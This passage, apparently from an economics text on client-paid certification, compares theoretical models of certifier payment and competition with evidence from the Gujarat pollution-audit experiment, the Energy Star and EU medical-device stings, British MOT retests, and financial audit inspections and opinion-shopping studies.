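Certifiers could charge buyers instead of sellers. Stahl and Strausz compared the two arrangements and concluded that buyers learn more when the seller pays. When sellers pay, only those with good products buy certificates, so buyers can infer that an uncertified product is poor. If buyers pay, those who don't buy an inspection learn nothing, so some sellers of poor products charge a high price and hope that nobody checks. A certifier paid by buyers also profits from their uncertainty, and in the model it sets the fee that keeps them most uncertain. Buyer payment can still be better for society if a subsidy brings the fee below cost.

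This is a real argument for having the client pay, but it does not address the usual complaint, because Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier tells the truth. They leave out capture because, they argue, it depends on the details of each market, and a seller of a poor product would want to bribe the certifier whoever paid the fee. They also mention Stiftung Warentest, a state-subsidised German product tester, which used to order its test items from manufacturers but now buys them from shops, having found that manufacturers were manipulating the items.

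The 120 in the deterrence calculation comes from the client's ability to leave, not from the payment. A client that paid but could not choose its provider would have much less influence over the verdict. If buyers paid but the client still chose the provider, most of the problem would remain.

### Why the models disagree about competition

| Model | Can the certifier mislead buyers? | Effect of competition |
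|---|---|---|
| Lizzeri | No | Can lead to full disclosure |
| DeMarzo and colleagues | No | Standard is lower than under a monopoly certifier |
| Strausz | Yes, but buyers always find out | Certifiers that share the market need higher fees to stay honest |
| Bolton and colleagues | Yes, and some buyers trust it anyway | Issuers can shop for the best rating |

In Lizzeri's model, competition helps because certifiers try to attract good sellers. If a single certifier charges every seller nearly 0.5, a rival could offer to reveal exact quality for 0.1. A seller with quality 0.9 would switch and keep 0.8. As the better sellers left, the old certificate would lose its value. This argument assumes that certifiers cannot lie and that buyers understand the difference between the two certificates.

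If certifiers can bias their verdicts and buyers don't react, certifiers instead compete for low-quality sellers by being lenient. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, found that competing rating agencies inflate ratings more than a monopolist would. Competition also divides the future business that keeps a certifier honest. In the example from Strausz's model, two certifiers sharing the market equally would each expect future profits of about 0.56, less than the bribe of 0.75. Strausz predicts that price competition ends with a single certifier, which charges the lowest fee at which buyers can still trust it.

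The deterrence calculation supports the same conclusion. If a failed client has nowhere else to go, the chance of losing it might fall from 80% to 10%, and the penalty needed would fall from 2,400 to 300. A monopolist's bond would also include every client in the market. But buyers could not punish a lenient monopolist by switching to a stricter rival.

Bizzotto finds that competition between rating agencies can make issuers work harder on quality when the agencies care little about their reputation. When agencies care more, a monopoly does better, because competing agencies don't take account of the full benefit of a reputation for honesty.

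The most important difference for ISO certification is probably how buyers use the certificate. A company that needs one only to qualify for a contract has no reason to pay for a stricter audit if its customer accepts any valid certificate. Good companies then gain nothing from choosing a stricter certifier, so the competition Lizzeri described cannot start.

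## Experiments, covert tests and random re-inspections

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat need a yearly pollution audit to satisfy their regulator, and they gain nothing extra from a stricter one. Theory predicts that auditors will be lenient here. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this prediction by randomly selecting about half of the factories and changing how they got their auditors. Independent teams then measured the pollution again to check the auditors' reports.

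### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, samples the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

The court tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams need scientific qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board can bar an auditor for inaccurate reports. Even so, the board, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories outside the reform paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. The fee in Gujarat therefore didn't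 cover an honest audit, and many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. In Strausz's model, a low fee causes a different problem by making a certifier easier to bribe.

The sample included all 473 plants that the researchers found eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For two years, 240 of them carried on as before. At the other 233, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audit plants of this class, made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

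Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants under the old system. The auditors of these plants did not know that back-checks were possible. The table compares the two sets of measurements. Suspended particles are the dust and droplets in chimney gas.

| Measure | Group | Auditors | Back-checks | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants | Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 |
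| Readings within the limit, all pollutants | Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| Suspended particles just inside the limit (75–100% of it) | Old system | 73% | 19% | 54 |
| Suspended particles just inside the limit (75–100% of it) | Reformed system | 39% | 14% | 25 |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of individual pollutant readings as within the limit. Pollution varies from day to day, so back-checkers' readings would sometimes differ from those of honest auditors too, but they should be higher about as often as lower.

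The false passes look worse as a share of the readings that should have failed. Back-checkers found 44% of readings over the limit, and auditors must have passed at least 65% of those. The likelihood ratio of a pass was therefore at most 1.5, compared with 4.8 in VOSA's survey of British cars. Yet the auditors' pass rate was not perfect. They reported about 15% of readings as over the limit, which might have reassured anyone checking only for a provider that never fails a client.

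The back-checks also show that the bunching came from false reporting. If factories had been spending just enough to get under the limit, as Irish homeowners may have done with their energy ratings, the back-check readings would have bunched there too, and they did not. For suspended particles, 59% of back-checks were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. Back-checkers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. The researchers suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

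False reports of compliance were about 80% less common under the reformed system, but auditors still placed far too many particle readings just inside the limit.

### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Comparing each firm's reports across the two systems addresses the possibility that better auditors volunteered for the reformed one. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the reformed group than at one in the old system. Because these firms reported differently when the incentives changed, incompetence is a poor explanation for the false reports. Far fewer readings are available when the comparison takes account of the back-checks, so that evidence is weaker. The estimated effect within firms is about the same size, but a difference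 that large could have arisen by chance about 12% of the time.

Auditors can also be biased without intending it. Duflo and colleagues cite work from 1997 and 2002 by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If the bias is unconscious, the threat of punishment might do little to reduce it. But the Gujarat auditors responded strongly to a change in incentives, so their bias was not fixed.

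Much of the auditors' misreporting in the experiment was probably deliberate, because an auditor who invents a reading knows that nobody took the sample. The experiment is weaker evidence about an honest auditor who has to judge whether a company's risk assessment is adequate. That judgement leaves more room for unintended bias than a laboratory measurement does, and it is harder to back-check because a second auditor who disagrees may simply hold a different opinion.

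### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme 0.5% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.14, and capping the top 1% reduced it to 0.11. The researchers had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, since the plants had histories of violations and their other samples were also far above average. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

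The dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts, probably because of how the board enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they were above ten times the limit. A truthful report was likely to bring serious consequences only for the worst polluters, so the others had little reason to change. Accurate audits would presumably have even less effect in a market where nobody acts on the results.

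### Four reforms in one package

The researchers tested random assignment, the flat fee from a central fund, back-checks and accuracy pay together, so the experiment cannot show how much any one of them would achieve alone. This limits its usefulness to reformers, because the parts differ greatly in cost and in how much an industry would resist them.

Some evidence hints at the separate effects. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group, interrupting a steady decline. But every auditor in the reformed group became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors in the old system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their clients.

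The researchers argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency would still attract business. Without back-checks, an auditor could go on inventing readings and either keep the higher fee or share it with the factory. The results fit the previous section's argument that a client's power to leave matters more than its payment, but they do not test it, because the reform removed both.

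The reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant, including spending on pollution control, and the researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. Those figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm the pollution does.

The result is strongest for markets like Gujarat's, where limits are numerical, a second team can repeat the measurement within days, and a regulator sometimes shuts plants down. The researchers also warn that two years may be too short to see back-checkers begin to collude with auditors. They suggest that financial auditors might need assignments longer than a year, because learning a client's books takes time.

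Another problem is that roughly three in ten plants in each group did not file an audit report in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. The pollution survey suggests that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were among those that did not file. Reassigning auditors does not help when a client is never audited, and pass rates also exclude such clients.

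### Bogus products at Energy Star

Investigators who plant a fault themselves don't need a re-inspection to confirm that it exists. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fictitious manufacturers, with little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted the 20 bogus products mentioned earlier. The 15 approvals are more informative when the products are grouped by whether the programme required any independent verification.

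| Verification required | Products | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| By an independent third party | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Officials rejected both products after checking with someone other than the applicant. The investigators claimed that a trade laboratory had tested their ventilating fan, but when officials contacted the laboratory, it had no record of it. A similar check led officials to reject a light bulb. For the air cleaner in the second row, which was approved, officials asked the fictitious manufacturer whether the product met a safety standard and accepted its emailed assurance. The photograph of the air cleaner on the manufacturer's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

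Questioning the applicant did not help elsewhere either. Officials thought a dehumidifier's efficiency looked too high because it was 20% better than that of the best similar product on their list. They asked the manufacturer to confirm the figure, then approved the dehumidifier. They approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes.

GAO designed the products to meet the energy requirements on paper, so even an official who checked every number against the standard would have approved them all. The test covered only the steps before approval. The programme also tested some products already on sale and relied on competitors to report one another, and either check might eventually have exposed a real manufacturer that made false claims.

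These results show that an examiner with no fee at stake can pass nearly everything if it relies on the applicant's own data. Because Energy Star was a government programme, they do not show what happens when the client pays a private examiner. Four products are too few to measure how well third-party verification works, although it produced every rejection. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* reports that the programme began revising its standards and certification processes after the embarrassment. Officials had already planned in December 2009 to require independent testing for certification of most types of product.

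### A hip implant that did not exist

In 2012, reporters from the *Daily Telegraph* and the medical journal *BMJ* tested examiners that did compete for clients. Before a medium- or high-risk medical device can go on sale in the European Union, an outside organisation called a notified body has to assess it, and manufacturers could choose among the 78 that existed at the time. The reporters invented a metal hip implant, based on a real one recalled in 2010 for safety reasons, and posed as its makers.

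*Undercover action*, by the journal's editor (Godlee, 2012), reports that the investigators approached 14 notified bodies and eventually submitted a full dossier to one. That body was happy with the design and said it would approve the implant, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes provisional approvals in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, and a fee that varied with whether the device passed. Such a fee pays the examiner directly for leniency, which the flat fee in Gujarat was meant to prevent.

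In *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, Cohen (2012) reports hearing in Seoul about a firm that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body and claimed more than 1,000 clients. "We only focus on how to help our clients," one employee said. Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations* (2012) reports that a Slovak body's representative in Hong Kong boasted of never having had an application rejected. Consultants advertise perfect records as proof of their skill in preparing clients, but this man worked for the body that assesses applications, and he evidently expected the record to attract a manufacturer with a dangerous implant.

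No notified body issued a certificate. A factory visit would have exposed the fraud because there was no factory, but a real manufacturer with the same bad design would have had one. The investigation is therefore good evidence that an examiner would accept the design, but weaker evidence that the whole process would have failed.

Hungary disputed the account of its role. Building Better Healthcare had reported that Hungarian officials offered advice on relabelling devices made in China so that patients would think they came from the EU. Hungary's Ministry of Human Resources wrote in *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* that the country's notified bodies knew the risks of the implant and gave the reporters no certificate, contract or even an offer, because there was too little data about the implant. The ministry's statement does not mention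 the advice on labels.

The investigation also cannot show how common such leniency was. Nothing suggests that the reporters chose the 14 bodies at random, and reporters looking for lenient examiners would have little reason to. But the most lenient examiner may matter more to patients than the average one, because approval by any notified body opened the whole European market. If each of 14 bodies had an independent 5% chance of accepting a bad device, a manufacturer that tried them all would get at least one approval about half the time. UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* records MPs' shock that manufacturers looked for the least stringent regime, which is opinion shopping between countries.

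The *BMJ* had once used a design better suited to measuring how often examiners miss faults. In a randomised trial published in 1998, its researchers inserted errors into a research paper and sent hundreds of copies to peer reviewers without telling them it was a fake. When many examiners get the same faulty item, an investigator can estimate the miss rate for each fault and compare groups of examiners. This is easier with a manuscript than with a company, since a fictitious company would need staff, records and premises to get through a full ISO audit.

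### Retesting cars at random

DVSA (formerly VOSA) still carries out the British surveys of recently tested cars. They use a random sample of real customers' cars, so they can estimate how often ordinary tests go wrong. The figures for three recent surveys come from Garage Wire's *Testing stations passing one in seven vehicles that should fail MOT*, AM Online's *One in 10 cars passed by MOT garages should have failed* (2023) and What Car?.

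| Survey | Cars retested | Should have failed but passed | Should have passed but failed | All wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 1,671 | 13.6% | 3.2% | 16.8% |
| 2021–22 | 1,732 | 10.1% | 2.1% | 12.2% |
| 2023–24 | 1,487 | 10.7% | 3.0% | 13.7% |

These percentages are almost certainly shares of all the cars retested, not of only the passes or only the fails. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall in false passes after 2019–20, but it could easily explain the small rise between the last two surveys.

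Converting the 2023–24 figures into error rates requires knowing what share of the retested cars the garages had failed. IMI's *What can we learn from the What Car?* gives a failure rate of about one in three for MOT tests in general, while garages had failed 44% of the cars in VOSA's 2010/11 sample. If the 2023–24 share was between those two values, 16% to 19% of passes were wrong, as were 7% to 9% of fails, and garages passed 21% to 26% of the unsound cars.

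Wrong passes are more common than wrong fails, but this does not by itself show that garages are trying to please drivers, because a hurried tester can overlook a worn part far more easily than imagine one. AM Online reports that examiners found at least one missed or wrongly recorded defect on 65.9% of cars in 2021–22, although the overall result was wrong for only 12.2%. Such frequent errors suggest that carelessness is widespread. Some disputes may also be matters of judgement. DVSA told the trade publication AT that equipment that uploads measurements automatically should reduce differences of professional opinion.

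Drivers choose and pay for their MOTs much as Gujarati factories chose and paid for their audits, yet the Gujarati auditors passed at least 65% of the readings that should have failed. Client payment evidently leads to much more leniency in some places than in others. British garages can earn money from repairs when a car fails, and their testers have the car in front of them. They also face action from an agency, which issued 24 disciplinary records and 179 warning letters after the 2019–20 survey, according to MOT Juice (2021). The surveys cannot show which of these differences matters most, because nobody assigned the differences at random.

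The survey itself probably deters very little. IMI puts the number of MOTs at 40 million a year, so any particular test has about a one in 27,000 chance of being included, compared with one in five for a reading in the reformed Gujarat system. A sample of 1,500 is enough to estimate a national error rate, but far too small to judge most of the country's 23,000 garages. DVSA relies on other enforcement to identify and deter dishonest ones. Its *How we're tackling MOT fraud* reports that the agency secured 32 successful prosecutions in 2024–25, up from 18 two years earlier, and stops around 300 garages a year from testing.

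Many of the serious cases are "ghost MOTs", in which a tester passes a car without ever seeing it. The survey would miss these almost entirely, because examiners retest cars at the garage and these cars never went there. Its estimate of false passes therefore covers mistakes and leniency in real tests but leaves out the worst fraud. In Gujarat, by contrast, the back-checkers could catch invented readings because they knew where to find the factory.

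## Statistical studies of financial audits and other client-paid checks

Repeating the audit of a large company would cost about as much as the original audit, whereas an examiner can retest a car in one visit. Statistical studies of financial auditors therefore rely on existing records of the opinions auditors sign, the faults regulators find in their files, and what later happens to their clients. These records cover thousands of companies, but the companies chose their own auditors, so it is harder than in Gujarat to tell a lenient auditor from one with good clients.

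### Why almost every listed company gets a clean opinion

The pass rate among accepted filings by listed American companies is close to 100% because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires a clean audit opinion. It does not accept accounts with an adverse opinion, a qualified opinion or a refusal to give an opinion, according to its *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017). A company that files such accounts is treated as having filed late and can lose access to simpler procedures for selling shares. The SEC rarely makes exceptions, and the company has to ask first.

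Much of the high rate of clean audit opinions comes from companies correcting errors before the auditor signs. The auditor examines draft accounts, and a company that needs its filing accepted has a strong reason to fix any material errors. If auditors found such errors in 30 of 100 drafts and all 30 companies corrected them, all 100 companies would receive clean opinions, with no false passes. But the auditor's public report does not list the corrections, so an outsider cannot tell this market from one where auditors found nothing because they hardly looked.

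Auditors can give bad news in two other ways that the SEC accepts, and they do so much more often. One is a going-concern warning, which means the auditor has substantial doubt that the company can stay in business. Ideagen's *Going concern opinions*, which covers more than 6,700 annual reports for the 2025 financial year, puts the rate of these warnings at 19.6% overall, 36% among smaller companies and 0.3% among the largest. About four in five companies therefore had a clean opinion with no warning.

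The other is a report on internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures* reports that 3.8% of companies in the largest size class and 37.3% in the smallest had an adverse report in 2025. The smallest companies do not need an auditor's report on their controls, so most of their adverse reports must come from their own managers.

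Timing helps explain why companies fail audits of their controls more often than audits of their accounts. The report on controls describes their state on the last day of the financial year. If that year ends in December, a company can still correct an error in its accounts in February, but the report will still show a failure in controls that were repaired after year-end.

Even a visible failure rate can mislead. The share of adverse control reports has fallen for two years in a row, but Ideagen attributes the decline to companies leaving the market rather than to companies fixing their controls. About a third of the decline came from the collapse in filings by SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy another business. Of the adverse reports by managers in 2025, 76% came from companies that had also reported a problem the year before.

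### What inspectors find in auditors' files

Regulators can check an audit opinion by reading the auditor's working papers. American accounting firms used to review one another, but after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, replaced these reviews with independent inspections, as Hilary and Lennox explain in *The credibility of self-regulation* (2005). The PCAOB's main measure is the "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it (PCAOB, *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities*, 2025).

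In 2025, inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms and found such a deficiency in 23% of the audits. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the breakdown below. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
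| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

The firms in these groups change over time. BF Borgers, for example, was among the other US firms with more than 100 listed clients in 2023 but not in 2024. The PCAOB also inspects audits of brokerage firms, where results are worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

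Results for a single firm are based on small samples. Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that 64 audits were inspected at each of the Big Four. Deloitte and EY each had three deficient audits, a rate of 5%, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. KPMG had the highest rate, 13%, but the difference between its eight deficient audits and Deloitte's three could well be due to chance.

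The inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and only some at random, so the 23% figure can't be applied to American audits as a whole. Inspectors elsewhere do the same, and Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* notes that inspection programmes do not select representative samples of a country's audits.

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), recently tested how much choosing riskier audits for inspection affects the results. It added a sample of lower-risk audits to its usual selection at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality between the two groups, according to its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*. This is some evidence that choosing risky audits does not greatly exaggerate the problem at those firms, but with only 103 inspections in total, the test could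 easily have missed a moderate difference.

The FRC inspected 116 audits in its 2025–26 cycle and judged that 79% were good or needed only limited improvements. That share was 83% at the six largest firms and 46% at the others, but the second figure comes from only 13 audits. Three of the 116 audits needed significant improvements. The American and British rates are not directly comparable, because the two regulators select audits differently and grade them on different scales.

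British inspectors most often criticised the auditing of impairment, the question of whether an asset is worth less than the accounts claim. They found problems in 49% of the inspections that covered it, usually because auditors had not properly evaluated or challenged the client's assumptions. Deference to a client is hardest to prove in this kind of judgement. The FRC lists causes that audit firms themselves identified, including familiarity with the client and a tendency to look for confirming evidence. The list also includes poor planning and late review by senior staff, which would weaken an audit even if the auditor had nothing to gain from a pass.

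### Whether audits improved or inspectors softened

The fall in US audit deficiency rates could mean that inspectors have become more lenient, just as a high pass rate could mean that an auditor is lenient. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Random variation would produce a drop as large as the last one about once in 14,000 times, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the remaining ones are better audits, easier clients and more lenient inspectors.

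The commentary in CLS Blue Sky Blog leans towards the explanation that inspectors were lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would have abolished it. Audit firms can also contest a draft inspection report before the board publishes it. The previous year, the board dated all four reports the same day, but this time the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July. The commentary suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, but concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process.

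EY's figures allow a partial test of that theory. Inspectors found 18 deficient audits at EY in 2024. By December 2025, EY already expected a deficiency rate of 9% or less for the new cycle, or about six of 64 audits, and the final count was three. The new chair and the other new board member took office only in February 2026, so they could have removed about three findings at most. The rest of the improvement, about 12 findings, came before they arrived. The inspectors, who spent 2025 working for an agency under threat, may still have become more reluctant to raise findings.

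EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its improved results. It had also dropped dozens of audit clients, which is a form of client selection. An auditor that drops its most difficult clients will have fewer deficient audits even if it does the remaining audits exactly as before. Those clients would normally need another auditor, so one might expect results at smaller firms to get worse. Results improved there too, although many other factors could have outweighed the effect of taking on these clients.

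The other groups in the table provide only weak evidence about whether inspectors became more lenient. The fall across all four groups of American firms could reflect more lenient inspections or better auditing across the industry. Foreign firms in global networks did slightly worse than the year before, which is slight evidence against inspectors having become more lenient with everyone. But inspectors examine many of these firms only once every three years, so the two years cover different firms.

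Inspectors may also have been too harsh before. According to CAalley, audit firms have argued privately that deficiency rates rose after the pandemic partly because inspectors reported minor errors that they would once have left out. Having one team re-inspect a random mix of files from both years, without knowing the first inspectors' conclusions, could settle much of this. The PCAOB's chairman says the board is trying to identify the reasons for the improvement.

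### Deficient audits and false opinions

An audit is deficient if the auditor did not do enough work to justify its opinion, but the opinion may still be right. A garage that passes a car without testing the brakes has done a deficient inspection even if the brakes work. The Center for Audit Quality stresses this distinction on behalf of the audit profession in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The PCAOB reviewed 312 audits at the six largest firms in 2025 and found about 39 of them deficient. Only one of the 312 led to a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

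The profession is right that a deficient audit does not mean the accounts were false. But more of the 39 sets of accounts may have been false than the one that was restated, because a company restates its accounts only after somebody discovers an error. An auditor who skipped the relevant work is less likely to discover it. Inspectors are not well placed to find it either, because they read parts of the auditor's files and do not redo the company's accounts.

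The deficiency rate measures how often auditors passed clients without enough evidence to support their opinion. This is useful to someone deciding how much to trust auditors, but it is not P(pass | does not), the probability that an auditor passes a company whose accounts are wrong. The rate is also not an upper limit on false opinions, because the PCAOB does not design its inspections to find every fault in an audit, and even a careful auditor can miss a well-hidden fraud.

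### Control weaknesses that nobody reported

Reports on internal controls come closer to giving that probability. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied companies that had restated their accounts and had control weaknesses at the time of the original errors, and checked what the companies and their auditors had reported about controls in those years. Only 32.4% had reported a weakness. The rest had reported that their controls were effective, and the share that reported a weakness fell over time.

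Taken at face value, 68% of the companies passed when they should have failed. That is about the same as the rate for pollution audits in Gujarat (at least 65%) and much higher than the rate for British MOT tests (roughly a quarter or less). The main strength of the design is that every company in the sample had a weakness, so the passes cannot be explained by the clients being sound.

Its drawback is that the sample includes only companies that restated their accounts. An auditor who finds a weakness may do extra work and get the accounts corrected before publication, leaving nothing to restate, so the sample includes auditors' misses but not these successes. The invented figures below show how this can make the better of two auditors look worse, assuming that every uncorrected weakness leads to a restatement.

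| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Clients with a control weakness | 100 | 100 |
| Auditor finds and reports the weakness | 80 | 50 |
| Of those, accounts corrected before publication | 70 | 10 |
| Companies that later restate | 30 | 90 |
| Restating companies that had reported the weakness | 10 (33%) | 40 (44%) |

Rice and Weber found that clients of the largest audit firms were less likely to have reported their weaknesses, which seems to contradict DeAngelo's argument that bigger firms are more independent. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result because auditors influence which companies restate in the first place.

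Other results suggest leniency more strongly. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money from outside or if they paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. In both cases the company or its auditor had more to lose from bad news. But companies that buy a lot of consulting from their auditor may also have more complicated businesses, in which weaknesses are harder to find, so the fees may not explain the lower reporting. Weaknesses were reported more often when the auditor put in more effort, which suggests that weaknesses were missed as well as concealed.

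Companies that had recently changed auditor were also more likely to report a weakness, possibly because a new auditor has no earlier clean report of its own to defend. This is some evidence against the assumption that companies usually change auditors to get a more lenient one.

Companies may not even benefit from honest reporting. In a follow-up, Rice, Weber and Wu looked at 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, of which 134 had reported control weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News' *Study* (2015). Those 134 were more likely to be penalized than the rest. The researchers' explanation is that managers who have reported a weakness cannot easily claim later that they knew nothing about it. The pattern held even with evidence of intentional misstatement, according to a summary by the American Accounting Association. The companies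 that gave warnings may also have had worse errors. If not, a manager who stays quiet avoids both the bad report and some of the risk of punishment, and has little reason to want a thorough auditor.

### Going-concern warnings and bankruptcies

Researchers can compare an auditor's opinion with whether the company later went bankrupt. If a company collapses within a year of a clean opinion with no going-concern warning, it is natural to suspect that the auditor ignored signs of trouble. Auditors can also make the opposite error and warn about a company that survives.

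A client that fails without a warning, or survives after one, proves little by itself, because the auditor is judging a risk. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 clients that each have a 1% chance of failing within the year. No warning is justified for any of them, yet about ten will fail. If another 100 clients each have a 30% chance of failing and the auditor warns about all of them, about 70 will survive, even though the warnings were reasonable.

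Many companies evidently survive a warning. According to Ideagen, more than 70% of the warnings in the 2025 financial year were repeats, so those companies had lasted long enough to get at least two in a row. Some auditors may have repeated a warning because they thought it safer than risking a failure they hadn't warned about. To detect leniency, a researcher would need to compare auditors whose clients were equally likely to fail, and check whether those that warned less often had more clients go bankrupt without a warning. Comparing raw rates would mostly show which auditors had the weaker clients, because warnings are over 100 times as common among small companies as among the largest.

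### The opinion another auditor would have given

Studies of opinion shopping have to estimate what opinion a company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about keeping or replacing its auditor. Early researchers in the United States compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. The new auditors were generally no more favourable, so the researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

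The economist Clive Lennox showed why comparing companies' audit opinions before and after they switch auditors is misleading, first with British data in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000). Companies that want a different auditor are often in worsening trouble. Suppose that 20 of 100 such companies got an unfavourable opinion last year. This year their old auditors would give unfavourable opinions to 60 of them, and new auditors would do so to 45. If all 100 switch, unfavourable opinions rise from 20 to 45, so switching seems to have backfired even though it spared 15 companies an unfavourable opinion.

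To estimate both outcomes for every company, Lennox used data on companies that kept their auditors and companies that changed them, and modelled how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depended on a company's circumstances and on whether it had switched. He then calculated this chance for each company with its existing auditor and with a new one. The difference is the company's expected gain from switching. If companies dismiss auditors more often when this gain is larger, they are behaving as opinion shoppers would.

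Companies engaged in opinion shopping in Britain, and *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) found the same in the United States, estimating that it motivated 17% of auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others. A company that waits can better predict its auditor's conclusion and leaves the next auditor less time to find problems.

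Lennox also found that audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's auditing, were less likely to approve auditor dismissals that looked like opinion shopping. This is some evidence that insiders recognised what was happening. When a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave, either in protest or because managers had pushed them out.

This method can account for differences between companies that switch auditors and companies that stay only if those differences appear in the data. For example, a struggling company that has just secured a new loan may find it easier to attract another auditor, and that auditor would have a good reason not to issue a warning. If the loan is missing from the data, the model would count the missing warning as a gain from switching. Even a correct estimate shows only that the two auditors would have disagreed, not which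 of them was right.

Later research on that second problem is mixed. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* reports that a study of more than 11,000 distressed American companies from 2004 to 2012 linked opinion shopping to lower audit quality and a greater likelihood of audit failures. If opinion shoppers had simply found better-informed auditors, their audits should have been more reliable. In contrast, Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that switched offices within the same audit firm. These companies got more favourable going-concern opinions, but the researchers concluded that they were mostly looking for larger offices with the right expertise.

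Whether companies shop for opinions between audit firms or between partners within a firm seems to vary by country. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied Lennox's method to Spanish companies and found successful shopping between firms but none between partners. An earlier study had found shopping between partners in China. In the United States, opinion shopping is more common where audit firms compete more, according to The Trusted Professional's *Study*. This agrees with the models in which certifiers can bend their verdicts, but places with many audit firms may also have different kinds of clients.

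According to the PCAOB's *Data Points*, 29% of American companies that had to make a major restatement from 2005 to 2024 had changed auditor in the year before it, compared with about 11% of companies in general. Troubled companies may have been leaving strict auditors. But the difference could also reflect the new auditors' rigour, since an auditor who goes through the books carefully will find the previous auditor's mistakes. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to know who discovered each error.

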